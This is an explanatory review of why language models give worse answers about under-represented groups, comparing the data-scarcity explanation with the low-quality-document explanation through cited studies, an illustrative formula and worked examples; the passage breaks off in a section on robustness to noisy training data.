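# Too Little Training Data or Poor Training Data: Two Explanations for Worse AI Answers About Some Groups

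## The two explanations and how they differ

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text of its own. The quality of its answers depends partly on whom they concern. Models that do well on general English tests often make mistakes about Indian history, law and regional culture, according to *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a set of factual questions about India in 20 languages. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a smaller set about Nigerian health and population statistics, was motivated by a similar concern about under-represented regions. Bigger models have not solved the problem. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found that failures on rare and cultural knowledge persist even though average performance has improved.

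Two explanations suggest themselves. Perhaps the model saw too little text about the group. Or perhaps it saw plenty, and the text was bad.

### Two kinds of request

Suppose a user asks a model which crop is the traditional staple of the Berom, a people of Nigeria's Jos Plateau. The user then asks for a short program to check account numbers for a savings cooperative run by Berom farmers.

The crop question is about the Berom, and answering it requires a fact about them that the model either learned in training or did not. The request for a program is an incidental mention, a prompt that names a group although the task does not depend on it. Deleting the word "Berom" would not change the correct program.

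Even incidental mentions sometimes affect a model's answers. Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Cultural Translation*, took 1,198 school arithmetic problems and swapped the names, foods and places for ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname. For example, Lisa and Peter, who sell chocolate bars, became Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah, who sell *sai bhaji*, a Pakistani dish. The numbers and logic stayed the same. Accuracy fell by 0.3% to 5.9% for the 14 models tested, all from earlier generations. *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free* (2025) gives the natural measure of such a drop, which is accuracy on the original problems minus accuracy on the adapted ones. For arithmetic, at least, the drop seems modest. In *MGSM-Pro* (2026), a similar multilingual test, changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it a great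 deal. The dispute over whether DeepSeek, a Chinese model, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet also concerns incidental mentions.

### What a model takes from its corpus

Both explanations rest on how a model learns. In pretraining, its first and longest stage of training, the model works through a large body of text called the pretraining corpus and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next a little more probable. This procedure does not mark any statement as true. The model learns the distribution of language in the corpus, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

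So if documents about the Berom keep mentioning acha, a West African cereal, "acha" becomes a likely answer to the crop question. A dozen such documents may be too few, but a thousand are probably enough. If a thousand documents mistakenly mention yam instead, the model learns "yam" in the same way. The answer therefore depends on both how often the group's name appears and which words usually appear with it.

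Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, could observe both effects because they used OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus anyone can search. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears, 300 times per culture and topic, and traced the dishes and garments back to the training documents. The model had memorised more dishes for cultures that appear in more documents (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match). For clothing, it had memorised even one garment for only 45 of the 110 cultures. When it had no memorised item to draw on, the model often produced chicken, rice or meat, jeans or a shirt, items so common in the corpus that they turned up for more than half of all cultures. In other cases it named an item from a different culture, such as kimonos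 for Koreans, a mix-up that plausibly comes from documents that mention Japan and South Korea together. Li and colleagues counted documents and measured how closely each one concerned a culture, but did not grade them for accuracy, so their results provide a lot of evidence about quantity and association and none directly about quality.

Chicken and rice are an example of a fallback, which is the general knowledge or guess a model relies on when it has learned little about the group itself. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) relays an earlier finding that a model often answered "America" when the correct answer was a rarely mentioned place, such as a town in Namibia. Users will not easily spot a fallback. In the tests of *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models, since most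 benchmarks give no marks for "I don't know" and a guess can only help the score.

### Quantity and quality

Two quantities distinguish the explanations. Let *N* be the number of documents about a group in the corpus, and let *q* be the share of those documents that are good. The meaning of "good" depends on the task. It means accurate if the task is to state a fact, and competent and secure if the task is to write code.

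*Data scarcity* means that *N* is small, whatever the value of *q*. *Low-quality co-occurrence* means that a large share of the documents in which the group appears are wrong, careless or otherwise poor (a low *q*), however large *N* is.

Scarce data and poor data can each produce errors without the other. Kalai and colleagues prove a result about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes that every document is correct (*q* = 1), so these errors come from scarcity alone. They treat errors copied from the training data separately, as "garbage in, garbage out". *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, uses the false claim that vaccines cause autism as an example of a copied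 error. Text about vaccines is plentiful, but a model can still absorb the claim because so many people have repeated it.

A warning about words is needed here, since "co-occurrence" has a second use in this literature. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) takes the question of which city Dante was born in and counts the documents where "Dante" and "Florence" co-occur. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) likewise counts how often the subject and object of a fact appear together. The clearer name for such a figure is the *relevant document count*: the number of corpus documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. It measures quantity only. A document that denied Dante was born in Florence would add one to the count, just as a good biography would. A researcher who reports "low co-occurrence"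 in this sense is therefore reporting scarcity, and has said nothing about whether the documents are any good. (To make matters worse, *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) uses the word for bare statistics about which words appear together, as opposed to real knowledge of how two things are related.)

### An illustrative formula

A simple formula shows how the two quantities combine. It is a teaching device, and nobody has fitted it to data:

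accuracy = *s*·*q* + (1 − *s*)·*f*, where *s* = *N* / (*N* + *k*)

Here *s* is the weight that the group's own documents carry in the answer. The remaining weight, 1 − *s*, goes to the fallback, whose accuracy is *f*. The two weights are equal when the number of documents, *N*, equals the constant *k*. The model relies mostly on the fallback when *N* is far below *k*, and mostly on the group's documents when *N* is far above it.

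Blending a specific estimate with a general one is an old idea. Earlier language models counted short sequences of words, but some sequences were too rare to give reliable estimates. *HITgram* (2024) describes the usual solution, which was to mix in estimates from shorter, more common sequences and weight each by its reliability. Chen and Goodman compared many versions of this method in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*.

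The formula also assumes that *k* falls as models grow, so that a larger model needs fewer documents to learn the same thing. Research on a related subject gives this decent support. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the references they gave. Recall improved with the size of the model and the amount of literature on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation among 16 of the models. Their fitted curve, like *s*, is S-shaped in the logarithm of topic frequency, but it is much flatter. Ten times as much literature added about 0.08 to recall on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas ten times as many documents can move *s* by as much as 0.5. The study also tested academic references rather than facts about peoples. So the direction of the assumption looks right, but the exact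 numbers below can't be trusted.

Take four groups, with *k* = 1,000 and *f* = 0.2.

| Group | *N* | *q* | *s* | Accuracy | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.84 | Nothing much |
| B | 100 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.26 | Scarcity |
| C | 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.38 | Poor material |
| D | 100 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.22 | Both |

For group A the sum is 0.91 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.84. Groups B, C and D all score badly, and a tester who saw only their scores could not say why. B and D are especially hard to tell apart, since their scores differ by only 0.04 even though their documents differ greatly in quality. This happens because a model that has learned almost nothing from a group's documents also picks up almost none of their mistakes.

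The main simplification in the term *s*·*q* is that models reproduce good and bad material in proportion, so if 40% of the documents are good, 40% of what the model learned from them comes out right. Real models may do better when errors are scattered. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) found that a small model modestly favored correct answers over random errors, but mostly did not favor them over consistent false rules. Kalai and colleagues point out that later stages of training also remove some common misconceptions. Group C's 0.38 does not account for either effect.

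The value *f* = 0.2 suits the crop question, where general knowledge is a poor guide, but not the savings cooperative, where the group is mentioned only incidentally. A model that has read nothing about the Berom can still draw on everything it has learned about checking account numbers, which serves it well here. With *f* = 0.9, group B rises to 0.90, as if scarcity did not matter, while group C stays at 0.45. This certainly exaggerates the harm to C, since most of such a prompt is about code, and a model would hardly give the group's name nine-tenths of the weight. It may also understate the harm from scarcity. Karim and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar words can themselves disturb a model's reasoning, and they credit Mistral Saba's good results on the Pakistani problems to its Middle Eastern and South Asian training data. Still, the asymmetry seems real. Scarcity readily explains why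 a model lacks a fact about the Berom, but less readily why it would write worse code for them.

### Why the distinction matters for remedies

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, tell a story about two engineers. One is building a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that predicts which job candidates are suitable, and it rarely picks women. He follows her example and collects many more records of women, but nothing changes. His records used human ratings of the candidates as a proxy for their actual ability, and the additional ratings came from the same source and had the same bias.

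The formula gives the same result. With ten times as much text of the same kind, group B's accuracy rises from 0.26 to 0.55, while group C's rises only from 0.38 to 0.40. Group C's accuracy stops there because more text of the same kind can't raise accuracy above *q* when the fallback is worse than *q*. If a group's documents were worse than the fallback, adding more of them would lower its accuracy. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, work out a formal parallel for programs that predict outcomes such as income or mortality. They model each group's error as one part that shrinks as training samples accumulate and another that more samples can't reduce. The parallel is loose, because the second part in their analysis comes from limits of the model and from outcomes that the available data cannot predict, and they do not cover biased labels.

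Group C needs better text. Adding 10,000 good documents raises its accuracy to 0.68. Another option is a quality filter, a rule or classifier that removes documents judged poor before training. If a filter removes 5,000 of C's 6,000 poor documents, the group loses half its text, but its accuracy rises to 0.70. An equally strict filter barely helps group D, whose accuracy rises from 0.22 to 0.23, because D had so little text to begin with. Raising D's quality to 0.9 without adding documents only brings it level with group B, at 0.26, and adding documents without raising their quality brings it level with group C.

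## The case for scarcity: fewer documents, fewer correct answers

If scarcity explains the gap, a model should be more likely to answer a question correctly when more of its training documents could have taught it the answer. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues tested this prediction in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (released in 2022, published in 2023). They counted the relevant training documents for a large set of trivia questions, compared the counts with several models' answers, and then trained a new model without many of those documents.

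### Counting the documents

To count documents about entities such as Dante and Florence, Kandpal and colleagues used an entity linker, a program that finds names in a text and matches each one to an entry in a database of people, places and things. A search for the two words would miss documents that call the poet Alighieri and wrongly count some in which Florence is a person. They ran the linker on five corpora, including The Pile (825 gigabytes from 22 mostly English sources), the English part of ROOTS (490 gigabytes) and C4 (305 gigabytes of web pages). This took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores and produced a list of the documents that mention each entity.

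They then ran the linker on two standard sets of questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. From the accepted answers to each question they kept the most common entity, such as Florence. From the question itself they kept the entity that shared the most documents with that answer, such as Dante. The relevant document count is the number of documents in which the linker found both entities. They dropped questions with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. This is sensible for trivia, but their results therefore don't cover facts that are truly absent from a corpus, and some facts about small peoples may well be absent.

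The models answered closed-book, with no documents to consult. BLOOM-176B, an open 176-billion-parameter model trained on ROOTS, correctly answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in the training data and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. Accuracy rose in the same way for the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on The Pile.

To test whether models simply do better on famous subjects, Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention the question's entity and, separately, those that mention the answer's entity. Accuracy rose with both counts overall, but among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count was related to accuracy. For the crop question, this suggests that a thousand documents about the Berom help very little unless some also mention acha.

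Human answers help test whether rare questions are simply harder. For questions in Natural Questions that five people had answered, Kandpal and colleagues marked one person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. This is probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and their Wikipedia articles, which people had in front of them, are short. The comparison therefore shows that rare questions are clear and easy to answer from the right text, and models also do better on them when given the right paragraph. Because people could read the article, the comparison doesn't measure human memory against a model's.

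### Removing the documents

Kandpal and colleagues next trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. This removed about 30% of C4. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion. The two models did about equally badly on questions that had only a few to begin with.

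The illustrative formula gives the same pattern. Deleting all of group A's documents would lower its accuracy from 0.84 to the fallback's 0.20, a loss of 0.64. Group B's documents are just as good, but there are so few that deleting them would lower its accuracy by only 0.06. Group C, with as many documents as A but worse ones, would lose 0.18. The large losses in the experiment therefore also suggest that the web's documents on popular trivia are mostly good, as one would expect.

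A flaw in the experiment is that the second model trained on 30% less text, which made it slightly worse in general. A general decline would also show up mainly on the well-covered questions, since those were the ones the first model often got right. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30% deleted would have shown how much of the loss on those questions came from having less text overall. Probably little of it did, because the general decline was slight and the loss on well-covered questions was large.

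Badhe and colleagues review several reasons why a model may not learn a fact from only a handful of documents. A rare fact causes few adjustments to the model's internal numbers, and later training on more common material can overwrite them. The training objective also rewards safe guesses. When describing an obscure person from eighteenth-century France, a model is usually penalized less for predicting "peasant" than for predicting a detail it has barely seen.

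Simply collecting more text may not help the groups that need it. The five corpora were built separately, but largely the same trivia questions were well covered in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Another crawl of the web would mostly add documents about subjects that are already well covered, such as Dante. Kandpal and colleagues also doubted that larger models alone would close the gap, and were more hopeful about retrieval.

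### Later work on frequency and recall

The models in that study date from 2022 or earlier. Newer research mostly confirms the result, and open corpora have made the counting more exact.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-7B through its training and tested it on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. At the last checkpoint they studied, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93. It was already that strong after about 125 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the way through training.

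They also tried to predict individual answers. In English, the best rule was to expect a correct answer whenever a fact had at least 108 documents. This rule was right for 82% of the facts, but the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have done almost as well. Document counts are useful for predicting the share of facts a model will know, but not very useful for predicting whether it will know a particular fact.

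Part of the remaining variation comes from how distinctive the names are. For *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025), researchers spent $560,000 training three models of their own, so that they knew exactly what was in the corpus. They tested these models and a fourth, smaller one on 12,468 facts. When they grouped facts with similar counts, the number of paragraphs that mention both subject and answer explained 68% to 75% of the variation in accuracy. They then replaced this number with a score from information theory:

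*I*(*s*, *o*) = *P*(*s*, *o*) · log [ *P*(*s*, *o*) / ( *P*(*s*) · *P*(*o*) ) ]

Here *P*(*s*) is the share of paragraphs that mention the subject, *P*(*o*) the share that mention the answer, and *P*(*s*, *o*) the share that mention both. Suppose a corpus has a million paragraphs, of which 1,000 mention a city and 100 mention both that city and a company headquartered there. If the company also appears in 1,000 paragraphs, the fraction in the brackets is 100. If it appears in 10,000, the fraction is 10 and the score is half as large. The researchers give the example that models recall NVIDIA's headquarters more easily than Apple's, because the word "Apple" appears in so many other contexts. After some rescaling, the score explained 78% to 84% of the variation, and including model size raised this to between 84% and 86%.

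By the same reasoning, a model may need fewer documents to learn about a people with a distinctive name than about one whose name has other uses. "Berom" rarely means anything else, whereas "Georgia" is both a country and an American state.

Many groups also have more than one name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same questions under different names for the same subject. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test of that model, 23.7% of such pairs of questions had one right answer and one wrong one. Changes of spelling affected the answers less than pseudonyms or initials did, so a model might answer a question about the "Birom", another spelling of Berom, reasonably well. Accuracy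 rose with the frequency of the particular name and often also with the frequency of the subject under all its names. Counting documents under only one name will therefore probably miss some that help.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful of these studies for separating quantity from quality. The researchers trained small models, with up to 1 billion parameters, on English Wikipedia alone, after marking every passage with the entities it mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". The number of passages that mention both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than how often people visit the subject's Wikipedia page. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports that this kind of joint count also correlates with how simply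 a model encodes a fact internally (0.82, against 0.66 for the subject's count alone).

Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it contains few contradictions. Its quality also varies much less than that of the open web, though its articles on obscure subjects are no doubt weaker than those on famous ones. Accuracy still depended on how often facts appeared in this corpus, which is good evidence that scarcity can make answers worse even when little of the training data is poor. But frequency did not fully determine accuracy. In the stretches of training the researchers examined, their largest model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times.

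The training corpora of the newest models are mostly secret, so researchers have to use substitutes for document counts. Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works on a topic when they tested academic references. For 37 of the 38 models, references were better on topics with more literature, with a median correlation of 0.55. The weaker models fell back on a small set of names. Qwen3 8B produced 236 references with only 62 different first-author surnames, and the name "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

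DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which had 32. This contrast probably overstates the effect of scarcity, because the prompt asked for ten references, almost a third of the literature on the second topic, which made the task harder. Across all 24 topics, this model's scores were almost uncorrelated with the amount of literature (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling effect, since the model got most references right whatever the topic.

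### Recall by country and region

The evidence so far concerns individual facts and topics. Evidence on the gap between groups of people, which is the gap that needs explaining, is plentiful but less direct.

Training data covers countries unevenly. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of OLMo 2, a fully open model. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and the great majority appear far less. If scarcity matters, recall should be worse for the countries mentioned less often.

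WorldBench, a 2024 test by Moayeri and colleagues, takes its questions from World Bank data. The World Bank publishes the same statistics for most countries, so a tester can ask nearly the same question about each. According to the summary in *BRoverbs* (2025), a paper on how well models understand Portuguese proverbs, error rates were notably higher for poorer countries, particularly those in Sub-Saharan Africa. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions over ten years, and every model tested showed substantial regional gaps. Badhe and colleagues describe a test called CPopQA, in which models ranked American holidays by popularity accurately but did much worse on celebrations in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

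A more recent test, *ListQA* (2026), tests models on questions whose answers are lists and groups the questions by the continent their source Wikipedia article is about. Models of every family and size did worst on Africa and Asia. These results barely affect the overall score because 78% of the questions are about North America.

These results fit the scarcity explanation but don't prove it. *ListQA* attributes the gap to the under-representation of Africa and Asia in training corpora, but it infers this from the low scores, which poor documents about Africa would also produce. Models also did at least as well on South America as on North America and Europe, which a simple account based on document counts would not predict, since English text about South America is surely scarcer. The South American questions may just have been few or easy.

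The results of *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) are similarly ambiguous. All the models tested fact-checked statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. The paper notes that reliable fact-checking resources may be scarce in under-represented regions. If so, models would find less material there, and less of it would correct false claims.

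The best evidence linking document counts to particular groups is still the study of dishes and clothing by Li and colleagues. It supports the scarcity explanation for facts about a people's way of life, though they did not rate the quality of the documents either.

### What a document count leaves out

Kandpal and colleagues checked their counting method by hand, reading one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained some relevant information but not enough, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building but doesn't mention that it was once the world's tallest brick building. The remaining 40% were not useful.

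None of these categories is for inaccurate documents. A page that gets the architect right and the date wrong could fall into any of them, depending on the question. Nobody checked the documents for errors, so we can't tell from the study whether questions with few relevant documents also had worse ones. If they did, part of the rise in accuracy from 25% to 55% would be due to document quality. Quality seems unlikely to be the main explanation for trivia, especially given the results from Wikipedia. It is a much more plausible explanation for a people whom outsiders write about rarely and carelessly.

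The counting method also works only for questions with a subject and an answer that documents can mention together, such as "In what city was Dante born?" A request for a program to check account numbers has no such pair, and Kandpal and colleagues left open whether a similar pattern holds for tasks other than factual questions.

### Incidental mentions and unfamiliar names

Scarcity gives little reason to expect a worse answer when a request mentions a group only incidentally, as the savings cooperative example showed. A model learns how to check account numbers almost entirely from documents that aren't about the Berom, so it can write the program without documents about them.

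A defender of scarcity can reply that an unfamiliar name itself disrupts how the model processes a prompt. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into units called tokens, keep common English words whole and break rare ones into several tokens. "Peter" may be one token and "Momna" three. Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that poor splits can make a model misread its input. On this view, the model still has the skill but applies it less reliably when the prompt contains many tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data.

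Arithmetic problems are a good test for such an effect, because changing a name doesn't change the answer. In *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, Tomar and colleagues adapted 1,319 school problems from the American test GSM8K to India, China, Japan, Korea and a mix of African countries, and gave them to six open models. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, had the largest drop in accuracy, 13 percentage points on the African version. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy hardly changed, and it rose by 1.3 points on the Chinese version. Karim and colleagues also saw their largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B, and their smallest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

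Few of the mistakes were about culture. Karim and colleagues sorted 18,887 errors and found that 54.7% were errors of mathematical reasoning and 34.5% were calculation errors, while only 4.0% concerned currencies and 4.5% family or other relationships. This fits the idea that unfamiliar names disrupt reasoning in general. But we would also expect reasoning and calculation errors on ordinary arithmetic problems, so the proportions alone don't show that the names caused them.

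Other details suggest that rarity is only part of the cause. In the study by Tomar and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's second-largest loss, 8.7 points, was on the Japanese version, even though the web has plenty of text about Japan. In one problem, a man watches television for two hours and then reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question is how many hours this takes in four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B correctly answered 36 when the man was named Jim. It left out the three times a week when he was named Rohan or Musa, but also when he was named Ken, which must be a very common name in English text.

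Altering a well-known problem may lower a model's score whatever the new names are. Karim and colleagues think GSM8K was very probably in the models' training data, which would give the original wording an unfair advantage. The adaptation can also introduce oddities. Tomar and colleagues' instructions were to change the currency but keep the numbers, so a 20-dollar item could end up costing 20 yen. In *MGSM-Pro*, just changing the names of people or items lowered Gemini 3.0 Pro's score by 1.8 points on average across languages, and DeepSeek V3's by 4.7 points. These drops are about as large as those Karim and colleagues found, though the languages and models differ.

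Both cultural studies compare the adapted problems with the published originals. It would be better to compare them with versions that swap in equally familiar details, such as Tom for Jim and doughnuts for chocolate bars, to separate the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of any change at all. Until someone runs that comparison, the fairest reading is that unfamiliar names do some harm, usually a few percentage points and mostly to small models. Scarcity can therefore explain a slightly worse program for the Berom cooperative, but probably not a much worse one.

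## The case for poor material: answers resemble the documents a group appears in

A model that knows how to do a task may still do it badly, because what it writes also depends on the kind of document it seems to be continuing. The web contains both good and bad code, so pretraining teaches a model to use signs of quality to predict which kind comes next. After sloppy code, for example, it predicts more sloppy code. A group's name could be one of these signs. If a group appeared mostly in careless documents, mentioning it would make careless text more likely, even in a program that has nothing to do with the group.

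This would explain why an answer gets much worse when a question mentions a group only incidentally, which is hard to explain by scarcity. It could also affect groups that appear in millions of documents. Bad documents can also harm factual answers in a simpler way, as in the earlier example of vaccines and autism.

### How a name can signal a bad document

Suppose that documents come in two kinds, careful and careless, and that a model's answer is a blend of what it would write in each:

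P(correct) = P(careful | prompt) · *a* + P(careless | prompt) · *b*

Suppose careful documents have an accuracy *a* of 0.95 and careless ones an accuracy *b* of 0.5. If a plain request for a program looks like the start of a careless document 10% of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.905.

Adding a group's name that is three times as common in careless documents as in careful ones triples the odds of a careless document, by Bayes' rule, from 1:9 to 3:9. Its probability rises to 25%, and accuracy falls to 0.84, although the model's ability to write programs hasn't changed. These numbers are made up, but they show that how much accuracy falls depends on how unevenly the name is spread between the two kinds of document.

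If the request also includes precise technical instructions, which are ten times as common in careful documents, the same name lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point, from 0.945 to 0.935. We should therefore expect the largest effects in short, vague requests that contain little other evidence of quality.

A model must also have seen a name fairly often to learn what kind of text usually surrounds it. The Berom are probably a poor candidate for this effect, for the same reason that bad documents barely harmed group D in the earlier table. A better candidate is a group that many people write about carelessly or with hostility.

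### Changing the source label and nothing else

The closest thing to a direct test of this mechanism uses websites' domain names instead of group names. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model, putting each document's domain name above its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. They then gave the model test questions under different domain names.

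On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday situations, the model got 60.9% right under the name of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% under that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. The model and the questions were the same, so the 7.3-point gap can't come from a lack of knowledge. With no domain name the model scored 54.7%, so most of the gap came from the trivia site's name raising the score, while the forum's name lowered it by only 1.1 points. On the other three tests, the forum's name lowered the score by between 0.6 and 2.9 points.

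A label can be useful in training even if it has no meaning. Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with scrambled codes and concluded that the labels helped mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A group's name could do something similar if it kept appearing in the same kind of document.

This result may not apply to most models, which don't see domain names above their training documents. Putting well-chosen domain names above the questions raised the average score of a model without this training by only 0.1 point. Wikipedia's name did make that model's free writing less toxic, so it had learned something about sources from ordinary text. A group's name is also a more natural cue than a domain name, because it already appears in the text. But the experiment doesn't show that a group's name would change a model's accuracy on an unrelated task.

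Two other studies found mixed effects from labels. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses matched the ordinary model's results after 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but labels for educational quality or topic had no noticeable effect on training speed. Perhaps the text itself already contains most of the information a quality score would add. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text from artificial grammars and found that labels can make a model worse, because it doesn't learn as well to infer a document's hidden properties from a short passage. This indirectly supports the mechanism, since it implies that models trained without labels do learn to make such inferences.

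### What junk text does to useful knowledge

Poor text can also stop a model from learning good text elsewhere in the corpus. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with biographies of invented people. They wrote the biographies from sentence templates, giving each person a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Because they made up the facts, they knew how much information the text contained and could estimate how many bits of it a model stored. When the corpus held only useful biographies and each fact appeared 100 times during training, their models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

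They then cut the useful biographies to one eighth of the tokens. The other seven eighths described people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored as little as a twentieth as much useful knowledge. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters would store about 5 million bits instead of 100 million. Longer training recovered most of the loss, with the models storing a third of the original amount after 300 appearances of each useful fact and about three quarters after 1,000.

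Allen-Zhu and Li shrank the loss from twentyfold to twofold by adding one special token, as a source label, to the start of every useful biography. With 300 appearances, the loss disappeared. The training did not identify the token as a mark of useful text, so the models must have learned this from the text that followed it. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to Wikipedia's domain name at the top of each of its pages.

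The junk was about other people, so this result does not prove that bad documents about a group produce bad answers about that group. None of the junk contradicted the useful biographies, and the useful people had a *q* of 1 in the illustrative formula. The damage seems to have come from the endless supply of new details, since the junk was not harmful when it repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people.

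Such junk would presumably make a model worse at facts about everyone, so it can't explain a gap between groups on its own. Good documents about some groups may be easier to recognize, however. Facts about Dante appear in encyclopedias, whose familiar style may work like the special token. If the good information about another people is scattered across forum posts and travel blogs, a model may learn less from it, even with the same number of documents. Allen-Zhu and Li didn't test this.

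### Learning which sources to rely on

A model may also absorb less from sources that have been wrong before. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then trained the model further on definitions, which said who an alias was, and on questions and answers, such as what xyz did for a living. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and definitions with the other never did.

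The next stage of training used definitions of new aliases, all true, again with both tags but without questions and answers. Afterwards, the model answered questions about an alias better when its definition had the tag that had been reliable earlier. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it also appeared with other models and datasets.

A model that learns less from unreliable sources will pick up fewer of their mistakes, which could help groups with poor documents. But in the second stage, the tag with the bad record also reduced what the model learned from true statements. If a group's name worked like that tag, the model would learn less than it should even from accurate documents about the group.

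We shouldn't put much weight on this possibility yet, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used artificial data and don't know for certain what causes the effect. They were also puzzled that, when they asked the model directly for the person behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one.

Other evidence suggests that models are poor judges of sources. According to the review of earlier work in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but reversed this preference once a less credible source had repeated its claim several times. This is a problem for groups that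 are the subject of popular myths, because those myths are repeated often.

### Do models tolerate bad data?

The main objection to this argument is that language models are surprisingly robust to bad training data. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on about 9 billion tokens of web text. They added incorrect text, in which random tokens replaced the real ones, so that up to half of all training targets were wrong. They trained the models with noisy data for longer so that every model saw the same amount of correct text.

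The loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real next token, so the typical probability fell from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 36. A model that had learned English perfectly well, but had also learned that half of all next tokens are random, would halve the probability of every real token, and this alone would add 0.69 to the loss. Nearly all of the 0.72 rise could therefore be a sensible adjustment to noisy data, with very little damage to what the model has learned about language. If so, the objection is even stronger than the raw figures suggest.

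Peng and Jin explain the result by how each example pushes the model's internal numbers in some direction during training. In their measurements, clean examples pushed in largely the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.52 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Corrupted examples had a similarity of about 0.001, so their pushes mostly cancelled out. This works only if each training step uses a large enough batch of examples. At the highest level of noise, training failed until the researchers made the batches twelve times as large.

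Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, likewise treat random noise as a reduction in the amount of data. For a task with yes-or-no labels, where each label is wrong with probability *η*, they derive an effective number of examples:

*D*(effective) = *D* · (1 − 2*η*)²

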